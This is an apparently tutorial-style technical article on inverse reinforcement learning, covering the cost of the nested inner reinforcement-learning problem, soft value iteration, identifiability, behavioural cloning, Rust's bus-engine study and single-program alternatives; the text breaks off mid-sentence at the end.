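# The inner reinforcement learning problem in inverse reinforcement learning: what it costs and how to avoid it

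## What inverse reinforcement learning computes, and why it runs one learning problem inside another

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, usually recorded demonstrations by an expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward, a number for each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Control engineers call the inverse problem inverse optimal control, and economists call it structural estimation, which they use, for example, to infer workers' preferences from the jobs they accept. Economists' standard model explains inconsistent choices by random shocks to utility, while machine-learning researchers use a model in which the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the two models predict identical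 behaviour when the shocks and the bonus have matching scales.

Most IRL algorithms start with a candidate reward, compute how a competent agent would behave under it, compare that behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the reward. Computing the agent's behaviour is the inner problem, and it is a complete reinforcement learning problem. The adjustments form the outer loop. Each adjustment changes the inner problem, so the algorithm has to solve it again, and these repeated solutions usually account for most of the computation.

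### States, rewards and the soft Bellman equation

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)$. These probabilities are called the transitions, or dynamics. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The horizon is the number of steps $T$ after which a task stops, or roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ if the task never stops.

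A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

(Many authors multiply by $1-\gamma$ so that the frequencies sum to one.) The expected discounted reward of a policy is $\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\mu^\pi(s,a)$, which is linear in the reward. IRL relies on this linearity throughout. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the value $V(s)$ is the corresponding total before the agent picks an action.

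Real experts are inconsistent, but a model of a perfectly optimal expert gives zero probability to any recording with a single mistake. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, avoids this by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, every set of demonstrations then has nonzero probability under the model, even when no interesting reward makes all of them optimal.

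Suppose the agent, in one state, chooses a distribution $q$ over actions to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)+\beta\,\mathcal H(q)$, where $\mathcal H$ is entropy and the temperature $\beta$ sets its price. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q_a\propto\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, and substituting that back turns the maximum into a log-sum-exp. The result is the soft Bellman equation, with its policy:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

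This equation has a log-sum-exp where the ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over actions. Kang shows that one pass of the recursion over all state-action pairs multiplies the largest error in $Q$ by at most $\gamma$. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated passes (soft value iteration) converge to it.

A simple example has two states, L and R, and two deterministic actions, stay and move. The discount is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the reward is 1 in R and 0 in L. Because the reward depends only on the current state, $V(R)=V(L)+1$. The equation for L becomes $V(L)=0.9\,V(L)+\log(1+e^{0.9})$, so $V(L)\approx12.41$ and $V(R)\approx13.41$. From either state, the agent's next state is R with probability 0.711. If it starts in L, it spends about 6.40 of its 10 discounted steps in R.

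### The objective and its gradient

Let $r_\theta$ be a reward with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $\mu^E$ be the expert's occupancy measure, which in practice is an average over the demonstrations. The entropy-regularised IRL objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\pi\;\langle r_\theta,\;\mu^\pi-\mu^E\rangle+\beta H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted entropy. For a fixed reward, the inner maximum measures how far the expert's collected reward falls short of the best attainable mixture of reward and randomness. The outer minimum picks the reward under which that shortfall is smallest. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the same objective with the signs reversed and a penalty on the reward.

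The best attainable mixture is just the soft value of the starting state, so the objective reduces to a loss in $\theta$ alone:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E[V_\theta(s_0)]-\mathbb E_{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Differentiating the expert's part is easy, since the demonstrations do not change with $\theta$. For the value, the derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the softmax, and the softmax here is the policy itself:

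$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q_\theta(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\nabla V_\theta(s')\big].$$

The right-hand side contains $\nabla V_\theta$ again, one step later. Unrolling it gives $\nabla V_\theta(s_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)]$, and so the direction that lowers the loss is

$$-\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

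For a linear reward $r_\theta=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of state and action features, $\nabla r_\theta$ is $\phi$. The update is then the expert's feature expectations minus the current policy's, and it stops when the two are equal. This condition is called moment matching. A policy that meets it has the same expected return as the expert under any reward linear in those features, including the unknown true one. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) runs the same recursion through the soft Q-function for any differentiable reward. The feature-matching argument no longer holds for nonlinear rewards, although Gleave and Toyer note that the method still seems to work well in practice.

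The trouble sits in the expectation under $\pi_\theta$. That policy is the optimal one for the current $\theta$, and no other policy will do, because the derivation replaced the softmax weights by $\pi_\theta$ at every step. Hence the nested procedure:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for $r_{\theta_k}$ and read off the policy.
2. Roll that policy forward to get its feature expectations.
3. Subtract them from the expert's, take one gradient step to $\theta_{k+1}$, and go back to the start.

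In the two-state example, let the reward be $\theta$ in R and 0 in L, and let the expert be the agent with $\theta=1$, starting in L. The only feature is presence in R, and the expert's expectation is 6.40. At the initial guess $\theta=0$, the optimal policy flips a fair coin, its expectation is 4.5, and the gradient is 1.90. A step of size 0.5 takes $\theta$ to 0.95. Solving for the optimal policy again gives an expectation of 6.31 and a gradient below 0.1, so the fit is nearly done after one step. An implementer who kept the coin-flipping policy instead would compute 1.90 again and step to $\theta=1.90$, where the correct gradient is about $-1.22$. If they never updated the policy, the computed gradient would stay at 1.90 and $\theta$ would keep growing without limit.

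The same gradient also has a statistical reading. The log-probability of an expert action is $(Q_\theta-V_\theta)/\beta$. When these terms are summed along a trajectory, with discounting, the values cancel in pairs and leave $-L(\theta)/\beta$ plus a residual, which collects the differences between $V_\theta$ at the state that actually followed and its expected value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) works out the consequences of this residual for finite-horizon problems. With unlimited data the residual averages to zero, and maximum likelihood and the min-max objective have the same solutions. If the dynamics are deterministic, it is zero on every trajectory. With a finite sample from random dynamics, it does not vanish and makes maximum likelihood nonconvex in general, while the min-max objective stays convex. This is a reason to prefer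 feature matching to maximum likelihood when fitting a linear reward to a small sample from a noisy environment, though the two are often treated as the same method.

A second, more dangerous shortcut is to use the older maximum entropy IRL model instead of maximum causal entropy IRL. The older model gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This avoids the recursion and is correct under deterministic dynamics, but it is wrong when outcomes are random, even if the transition probabilities are multiplied in. Gleave and Toyer show that the agent in such a model can in effect choose a lucky transition, with the logarithm of its probability added to the reward as a penalty. The model therefore favours risky routes that a sensible expert would refuse.

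### The same computation as a game

The min and the max can also belong to two players. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write IRL as the zero-sum game

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{f}\;J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f),$$

in which $J(\pi,f)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $f$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert. The reward player picks the $f$ that best separates expert from learner. The policy player picks the $\pi$ that closes the gap. If the reward class contains the true reward, a learner that no $f$ can separate from the expert performs at least as well as the expert on the real task, even though nobody has identified which $f$ is real.

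If both players always made their best reply to the other's last move, play could cycle, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. At least one of them has to move more cautiously, using a no-regret rule, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In a dual algorithm, such as maximum entropy IRL, the reward player follows the no-regret rule and the policy player makes a best response, which is an optimal policy for the latest reward. In a primal algorithm, these roles are reversed. Examples are the multiplicative-weights method of Syed and Schapire (2007) and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

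The textbook versions of the primal and dual algorithms both solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. The dual algorithm solves it for the newest reward, and the primal algorithm solves it for the average of all rewards so far. Swamy and colleagues find this backwards, because imitation should be easier than reinforcement learning from scratch when the expert's trajectories are available, yet the reduction replaces one easy problem with a long series of hard ones. The primal algorithm does not always need a full solve, because its guarantee requires only a no-regret rule. In suitable settings, online gradient descent, which makes a small update each round, is such a rule. The dual algorithm uses a best response, which is a full solve by definition.

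### Whether the task calls for a reward at all

The choice of method depends on whether the user wants the reward itself or only a policy that behaves like the expert. Knowing the reward is most useful when conditions will change. A marketing analyst cannot predict the response to a new offer by copying past behaviour, and a robot that will work in a new building needs the goal rather than the old route. Economists and cognitive scientists may want the reward as an explanation, without intending to run a policy. Learning a reward can also help statistically, because a small class of rewards restricts the learner to policies that make sense as the pursuit of some goal. If none of these reasons applies, the reward matters only through the policy it produces.

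Even when a reward is wanted, behaviour does not determine it. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and define

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

This is potential shaping, and it does not change the policy. Adding $\Phi(s)$ to every action's Q-value in state $s$ adds $\Phi(s)$ to $V(s)$, so the two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel in the soft Bellman equation for $\tilde r$, and $\tilde Q=Q+\Phi$ solves it. The policy depends only on the differences between actions' Q-values, which are unchanged. Along a trajectory the shaping terms telescope, so they change the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the correspondence exact by showing that shaping combined with positive rescaling of the reward is equivalent to an affine change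 of the return.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the original result for agents without an entropy bonus in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse, that any change of reward other than shaping or positive rescaling can alter the optimal policy in some environment. The converse covers all environments at once, but in a single environment an expert without the entropy bonus is compatible with far more rewards, including the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

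The entropy bonus narrows the feasible reward set, meaning all rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised it in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it out: every compatible reward has the form

$$\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[f(s')]$$

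for some function $f$ of the state, and every such $f$ gives a compatible reward. With $\beta$ fixed, rescaling is no longer harmless. Doubling the reward in the two-state example raises the probability of heading for R from 0.711 to 0.858, so the expert's rate of lapses reveals the scale. What remains free is one number per state.

That freedom is enough to stop a learned reward from transferring to a new environment. If $f=0$, the reward is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. In the two-state example, it equals $-0.34$ for moving from L or staying in R and $-1.24$ for the other two choices, and it reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly. Suppose the controls then change so that "stay" switches state and "move" does not. An agent with the original reward adapts, and its next state is still R with probability 0.711. An agent with the log-probability reward keeps choosing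 the same actions, so its next state is L with probability 0.711. The two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, and no number of further demonstrations from the old environment would distinguish them.

Narrowing down the reward requires extra information. One option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, which fixes it up to a constant in the two-state example but can leave more freedom in other environments. Another is to fix the reward of one action in each state by assumption. A third is to observe experts who have the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show can determine the reward up to a constant. All this assumes that $\pi_E$ is known exactly. Finite demonstrations add further ambiguity, because rewards that differ only in states the expert never visited can fit equally well and still lead to different behaviour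 there.

### What the learner can query

The other decision concerns what access the person fitting the reward has to the environment, and circumstances often determine it.

When the transitions are known, as in a small model or a board game, the inner problem is planning. Soft value iteration computes the policy, and a forward pass then computes the policy's occupancy measure without sampling noise.

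A simulator that can start from any state gives up exactness, but it lets the learner begin a rollout in the middle of a demonstration, where the expert has already found a good region, or compare two actions from the same state. A simulator with fixed starts allows only complete attempts from the beginning, as is mostly the case with physical robots. The learner then has to discover good states by exploring afresh for each new reward, which in bad cases makes the inner problem need so many samples.

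If the learner has only a log of states, actions and next states, such as physicians' treatment records, it cannot run a policy. It can still compute the expert's feature expectations as averages over the log. To compute the policy's feature expectations, it needs a transition model estimated from the same log, which typically covers little beyond what the expert chose to do. Otherwise, it needs an identity that eliminates the policy's feature expectations from the calculation.

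Occasionally one can also ask the expert what they would do in states the learner has reached, but the standard IRL set-up does not assume this.

### Behavioural cloning, the option without a loop

Someone who needs only a policy and has only logged demonstrations can skip both the outer loop and the inner problem by using behavioural cloning. This method, the baseline that any IRL method has to beat, treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and fits $\pi(a\mid s)$ by supervised learning, without a simulator or planning.

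Cloning also yields a reward without extra computation, though not a useful one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that maximum likelihood over a class of policies is equivalent to min-max IRL over the rewards $\beta\log\pi$ for $\pi$ in that class. Cloning is therefore IRL with the same log-probability reward that failed when the controls changed.

The better-known weakness of behavioral cloning is compounding error. Supervised learning assumes that test cases resemble training cases, but a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this can make the performance gap between the policy and the expert grow with the square of the horizon. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for steps that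 each cost between 0 and 1. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, it incurs at most $T^2\varepsilon$ more total cost than the expert over $T$ steps. This is because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about $\varepsilon$, and a mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy incurs high cost for up to $T$ further steps. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the bound is 10 units of extra cost. Some problems attain this quadratic growth.

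*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by what they match and relates each method's guarantee to the access it requires. In the paper's worst-case bounds, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining training error, and $u$ measures how much a single wrong action can reduce total reward if the expert takes over afterwards.

| What the learner matches | Runs in the environment | Queries to the expert | Gap to the expert |
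|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features on its own trajectories (most IRL) | yes | no | order $\varepsilon T$ |
| Q-values on the expert's trajectories (offline) | no | no | order $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| Q-values on its own trajectories | yes | yes | order $u\varepsilon T$ |

The bounds are not quite comparable, because $\varepsilon$ means something different in each row. In their cliff example, one wrong action traps the learner in a bad state for good. If the learner errs only in the first state, with probability $p$, it loses about $pT$ in expectation. Averaged over the $T$ states of the expert's trajectory, the cloning error is $p/T$, and the loss is $T^2$ times that. On the learner's own trajectories, the mismatch is about $p$ at every step, and the loss is $T$ times that. Both calculations describe the same policy and the same expected loss. Interaction helps because it exposes the learner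 to the consequences of its errors during training, when it can still correct them, but in IRL this requires rollouts.

The third row applies to DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues. It runs the learner, has the expert label the states the learner reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. When the expert can recover from a mistake in a few steps, $u$ is small and the quadratic growth disappears.

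How badly cloning does in practice depends heavily on whether actions are discrete or continuous. For discrete actions, error that grows with the square of the horizon is a worst case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that training with the log-loss can remove the dependence on the horizon in some settings. They show that for continuous actions the error can grow much faster than quadratically. They construct control problems with smooth, deterministic experts and dynamics in which disturbances die out exponentially fast. Even there, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator during execution exceeds the error attainable on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. In their simulation of one such system, every learned policy eventually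 did worse than taking no action.

The theorem assumes a particular form for the imitator's policy, whatever algorithm produced it, so it covers IRL from a log as well as cloning. Learning a reward first therefore does not by itself prevent compounding error. Exponential growth in the error can be avoided with policies of a different form, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, or with demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both approaches because changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert trajectories can avoid this growth, whatever the form of the policy. For stable systems, their proof also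 assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. If the learner does know them, some procedures avoid the exponential growth, though they might require a prohibitive amount of computation.

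## Solving the inner problem exactly, and counting what it costs

When the transitions are known and there are few enough states to list, soft value iteration solves the inner problem to any desired accuracy, and the amount of computation it needs is easy to work out in advance. This makes the exact nested procedure the natural reference point for every method that uses less computation.

### One inner solve, sweep by sweep

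Soft value iteration stores one number $V(s)$ for each state. A sweep is one pass of the soft Bellman equation over all state-action pairs. It computes Q-values from the stored values, then new values from those Q-values.

Take the two-state example with its true reward, and start with $V=0$ in both states. In the first sweep the future counts for nothing, so both actions are worth 0 in L and 1 in R, and the values become $\log 2\approx0.69$ and $1.69$. In the second sweep, staying in L is worth $0.9\times0.69=0.62$ and moving is worth $0.9\times1.69=1.52$, which raises $V(L)$ to 1.87 and $V(R)$ to 2.87. The values keep climbing towards 12.41 and 13.41, where the Q-values are:

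| State | stay | move |
|---|---|---|
| L | 11.17 | 12.07 |
| R | 13.07 | 12.17 |

In either state, the action that leads to R has a value 0.9 higher than the other action, so at temperature 1 the policy chooses it with probability $e^{0.9}/(1+e^{0.9})=0.711$.

After the first sweep, both values are 11.72 too low, and every further sweep removes a tenth of the remaining error. The error falls below 0.01 after 69 sweeps. An outer loop that makes 100 reward updates and starts each inner solve from zero therefore needs about 6,900 sweeps.

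Most of those sweeps don't change the policy. The gap between $V(R)$ and $V(L)$ is exactly 1 from the first sweep onwards, and later sweeps only raise both values together. Since the policy depends on differences between Q-values, it is already correct in the second sweep. A stopping rule based on differences between state values, rather than their common level, would avoid nearly all the work here. It would help much less in a long corridor with a reward at the far end, because the reward's effect on the values spreads back only one state per sweep.

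The lower the temperature, the more accurate the values need to be. If every Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, then so is every $V(s)$, and $\log\pi=(Q-V)/\beta$ is off by at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$. At temperature 1, an error of 0.01 changes an action's probability by at most about 2% of its value. At temperature 0.01, the same error could change it by a factor of about seven.

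### The general bill

Because each sweep shrinks the largest error at least by the factor $\gamma$, getting from an initial error $e_0$ to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes at most about this many sweeps:

$$\frac{\log(e_0/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\gamma)}\approx\frac{\log(e_0/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The number of sweeps depends only logarithmically on the accuracy, so the discount affects it far more. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the two-state example needs 944 sweeps.

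A single sweep costs $|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,b$ operations, where $b$ is the number of next states that an action can lead to. Kang gives the cost as $|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|$, which counts the average over next states as one operation. That is fair when $b$ is small, but if any state can follow any other, $b=|\mathcal S|$ and the cost is quadratic in the number of states. With $K$ reward updates, the total is

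$$K\;\times\;|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,b\;\times\;\frac{\log(e_0/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Feature matching also requires a forward pass to compute feature expectations from the policy. In the two-state example, the discount weights over all steps sum to 10, and those after the first 66 steps sum to less than 0.01. The forward pass can therefore stop after 66 steps, which takes about as long as the solve.

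When exact solution is impossible, the usual reason is the number of states. A continuous state space has to be approximated by a grid, and a grid with spacing $h$ in $d$ dimensions has on the order of $h^{-d}$ points. Consider a robot arm with three joints, each described by an angle and a velocity. Twenty grid points per dimension give $20^6$, or 64 million, states. With five actions and a discount of 0.99, one inner solve takes roughly 1,000 sweeps over 320 million state-action pairs, and 100 reward updates take about $3\times10^{13}$ individual Q-value updates. Halving the grid spacing multiplies this number by 64. Kang lists several refinements, including aggregated states and neural-network approximations, and judges that they extend the range of feasible problems without changing how the amount of computation scales.

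Warm starts reduce the number of sweeps without reducing accuracy. The learner starts each inner solve from the values it found for the previous reward instead of from zero. If no entry of the reward changed by more than $\delta$, no value changed by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the initial error is small when the reward step is small. In the two-state example, going from $\theta=0.95$ to $\theta=1$ takes 34 sweeps instead of 69, and going from 0.99 to 1 takes 19. A change of less than 0.001 needs no sweeps, because the old values are already accurate enough. Warm starts therefore help most late in the fit, when the reward has nearly settled. They shrink the logarithm in the formula but don't change the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ or the size of the grid.

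### Harold Zurcher's buses

Economists used the nested procedure well before machine learning took up IRL. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it. Rust wanted to infer the costs that would make those decisions sensible, using ten years of monthly records for 104 buses.

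The state is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine has a running cost that rises with mileage, while replacing it has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero. Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, but he would have replaced them all at the same threshold if only mileage mattered. Rust therefore added random shocks to the cost of each choice to represent factors that Zurcher could see but that were not recorded, such as a failed component or a full service bay. The shock distribution Rust chose gives the soft Bellman equation at temperature 1.

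Rust named the method the nested fixed-point algorithm, and it works as follows:

1. Estimate the transitions from the odometer readings alone. In a month, a bus stays in its mileage interval with probability 0.35, moves up one with probability 0.64, and moves up two with probability 0.01. This step needs no inner solve.
2. For the current guess at the costs, solve the soft Bellman equation and compute the probability of replacement at each mileage.
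3. Compute the likelihood of Zurcher's actual decisions and its derivatives, take an uphill step in the cost parameters, and return to step 2.
4. After convergence, re-estimate the costs and the transitions together, which gives valid standard errors.

The monthly discount factor was 0.9999. At that discount, plain sweeps need about 69,000 passes to reduce an error a thousandfold. Rust avoided them with Newton's method, which treats the Bellman equation as a system of equations to solve. Write $\mathcal T V$ for the result of one sweep, and $P_\pi$ for the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the current softmax policy. A Newton step is

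$$V\;\leftarrow\;V-(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}(V-\mathcal T V).$$

The same matrix gives the derivative of the values with respect to the reward parameters, $\nabla V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\nabla r_\pi$, where $r_\pi$ is the policy's expected reward in each state, so computing the gradient for the outer step takes little extra computation. Newton's method can fail if it starts far from the solution, so the algorithm begins with ordinary sweeps and switches when the error is nearly the same in every state, because one Newton step removes that kind of error. In the two-state example, the error is the same in both states after the first sweep, so one sweep and one Newton step replace all 69 sweeps. Each Newton step requires solving a linear system with one unknown per state, which takes general-purpose elimination time cubic in the number of states, so it is fast for 90 states but infeasible for 64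 million.

On an IBM PC, Rust's program took 240 seconds to evaluate the likelihood and its derivatives once. Solving the inner problem took 60 of those seconds, and processing about 16,000 monthly observations took the other 180. When the state space is small and the dataset is large, the inner problem need not take up most of the computing time.

The inner problem also has a large effect on the estimated reward. Rust fitted the same records with a discount factor of zero, which makes Zurcher completely short-sighted and removes the inner problem. If the estimates are converted to dollars using Rust's average replacement cost of $8,062, the forward-looking fit implies that an engine with 200,000 miles on it costs about $87 a month more to run than a new one. The short-sighted fit implies about $3,100 a month, roughly 35 times as much, because a manager who ignores the future would replace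 an engine only if it were already extremely expensive to keep. Despite this gap, the two models predict behaviour about equally well. Their log-likelihoods are $-6{,}055$ and $-6{,}062$ for 8,156 observations, though the difference is enough for Rust's test to reject short-sightedness.

### Planning is one cost, exploration another

The counts so far cover only the computation needed to plan with a model the learner already has. A learner without a model must also interact with the environment to find out what its actions do. The amounts of computation and interaction needed can differ enormously. For example, suppose a corridor has 20 states and a reward at the end, and in each state one of four actions leads forward while the other three lead back to the start. Planning in this corridor is trivial. A learner that acts at random needs about $4^{20}$, or a trillion, attempts to reach the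 end once, while a systematic learner that records what each action did in each state needs at most 80.

Swamy and colleagues adapt a construction by Kakade to show that, in some IRL environments, no systematic search method helps. Their example is a tree of depth $T$ in which each action leads to its own branch, so each of the $|\mathcal A|^T$ action sequences ends at a different leaf. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. The reward class contains one function for each leaf, equal to 1 at that leaf and 0 everywhere else.

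Suppose the dual form of IRL runs on this tree and fully solves for the best policy under the newest reward in each round. The reward player puts the reward on one leaf. No other node indicates which leaf it is, so the policy player has to try leaves until it finds the right one. In the next round, the reward player may move the reward to a different leaf, and the search starts again. Warm starts don't help, because knowing the way to the old leaf is no use in finding the new one. In the primal form, the policy player faces the average of all past rewards. Several leaves may then have rewards, with larger ones on the leaves the reward player chose more often, and the policy player again has to visit all the leaves to find the best. By the theorem, both forms need on the order of $|\mathcal A|^T$ interactions to get within half of the best achievable reward, or about a million with two actions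 and 20 steps.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can happen by accident. A reward model's initialisation can put a spurious reward on an arbitrary leaf, and the policy player then has to search the tree for it.

The theorem describes a worst case that relies on unusual conditions. Most fitted reward models are smooth functions of features such as speed or distance to a goal, so the learner can tell whether it is making progress. Successive reward functions are usually similar, so a policy trained for the last one is a good start on the next. In most environments, different action sequences also lead back to the same states, so what the learner discovers from one sequence helps with others. The theorem therefore does not show how hard the inner problem is in typical robotics or driving tasks. Swamy and colleagues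 note that fast planners and optimal-control routines make the inner loop efficient for some problems.

The bound also does not apply to every imitation method. Behavioural cloning solves this tree from a single demonstration, by going left at every step. If the tree were known, the IRL learner could solve it easily too, by tracing the path back in $T$ steps from the leaf its reward function favours. The bound is exponential because the learner has to explore from scratch, and starting the learner in states from the demonstrations is one way to avoid this.

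### One program in place of two loops

The nested procedure solves the Bellman equation exactly for every reward it tries, including the many that it will discard. The alternative is to treat the reward parameters and the values as unknowns in a single optimisation problem, with the Bellman equation as a constraint:

$$\max_{\theta,\,V}\;\sum_i\log\pi_{\theta,V}(a_i\mid s_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V=\mathcal T_\theta V.$$

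The solver may violate the constraint during the search, as long as the constraint holds at the end. Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed this method for economists' models and showed that it gives the same estimates as the nested algorithm. In their simulations of the bus problem, the method was up to a thousand times faster than the nested algorithm.

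Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015), in their comment on *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, found that Su and Judd had run the nested algorithm in that comparison with plain sweeps and without Rust's Newton steps. At a discount of 0.995, the plain version needed nearly 750,000 inner iterations per estimation. With Newton steps it needed about 145, and the count hardly changed as the discount approached 1. Both approaches then took less than a tenth of a second on 6,000 observations. The nested algorithm converged in all 1,250 runs at every discount, while the constrained program failed in 44 of them at 0.995. The difference in speed grew with more data. Their fitted trends put the nested algorithm at about 1.2 seconds for a million observations and the constrained program at about 16, because the constrained program has to go through the whole dataset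 repeatedly to compute derivatives for many more unknowns. Rust co-wrote the comment and so had an interest in the outcome, but the group used Su and Judd's own code for the constrained program. They still recommend the constrained program for moderate datasets, since a general-purpose solver spares the user from programming the inner loop.

Readers should therefore check how the baseline solved the inner problem when a paper claims that an IRL method is hundreds of times faster.

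If the expert's randomness does not need explaining, the problem becomes simpler still. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, optimise over the occupancy measure directly. A non-negative function $\mu(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the flow into each state balances the flow out:

$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a'),$$

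where $\nu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. These constraints are linear, and so is the return $\langle r,\mu\rangle$. Suppose the unknown reward is a weighted average of known features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$. The least favourable weighting puts all its weight on the feature where the learner does worst compared with the expert. The best policy against it maximises a number $B$ subject to the flow constraints and to $B\le\langle\phi_i,\mu-\mu^E\rangle$ for every $i$. This is one linear program, and the policy is $\mu(s,a)$ divided by its sum over actions. With an off-the-shelf solver, Syed and colleagues got their answer up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

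The policy this produces does not imitate the expert's lapses. In the two-state example, where the only feature is presence in R, the resulting policy is to move to R and stay there. This yields 9 discounted steps in R, against the expert's 6.40. That suits a user who wants to perform at least as well as the expert, but not one who wants to predict what the expert will do.

Inverse optimisation, a field that infers the objective of an optimisation problem from its observed solution, applies the same linear constraints to the reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, start from the conditions under which an expert is perfectly optimal. Restated for rewards (they use costs), there must be values $u$ with

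$$u(s)\;\ge\;r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[u(s')]\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

and with equality for every action that the expert takes. Both conditions are linear in $r$ and $u$ together, so a single convex program can find the feasible reward closest to a prior guess $\hat r$.

Real experts violate the equality. The expert in the two-state example sometimes takes each action in each state, so equality everywhere forces $u(L)=u(R)$, and a reward that depends only on the state must then be the same in L and R. The program would return a reward that gives the expert no reason to prefer either state. Junca and Leiva drop the equality and penalise the slack, which equals the expert's shortfall from optimal return, alongside $\alpha\|r-\hat r\|^2$. The result depends heavily on the weight $\alpha$, because a reward of zero also makes the shortfall zero. If the prior guess is the true reward and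 only the number $\theta$ in R is free, the two-state program returns $\theta=0.35$ for $\alpha=1$ and 0.93 for $\alpha=10$. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that can sample a next state from any state-action pair, but the bound on its iterations grows with the cube of the number of states.

An entropy bonus handles lapses without a prior guess, and the problem can still be a single convex program. For a linear reward, minimise $\mathbb E[V(s_0)]-\langle r_\theta,\mu^E\rangle$ over $\theta$ and $V$ together, subject to

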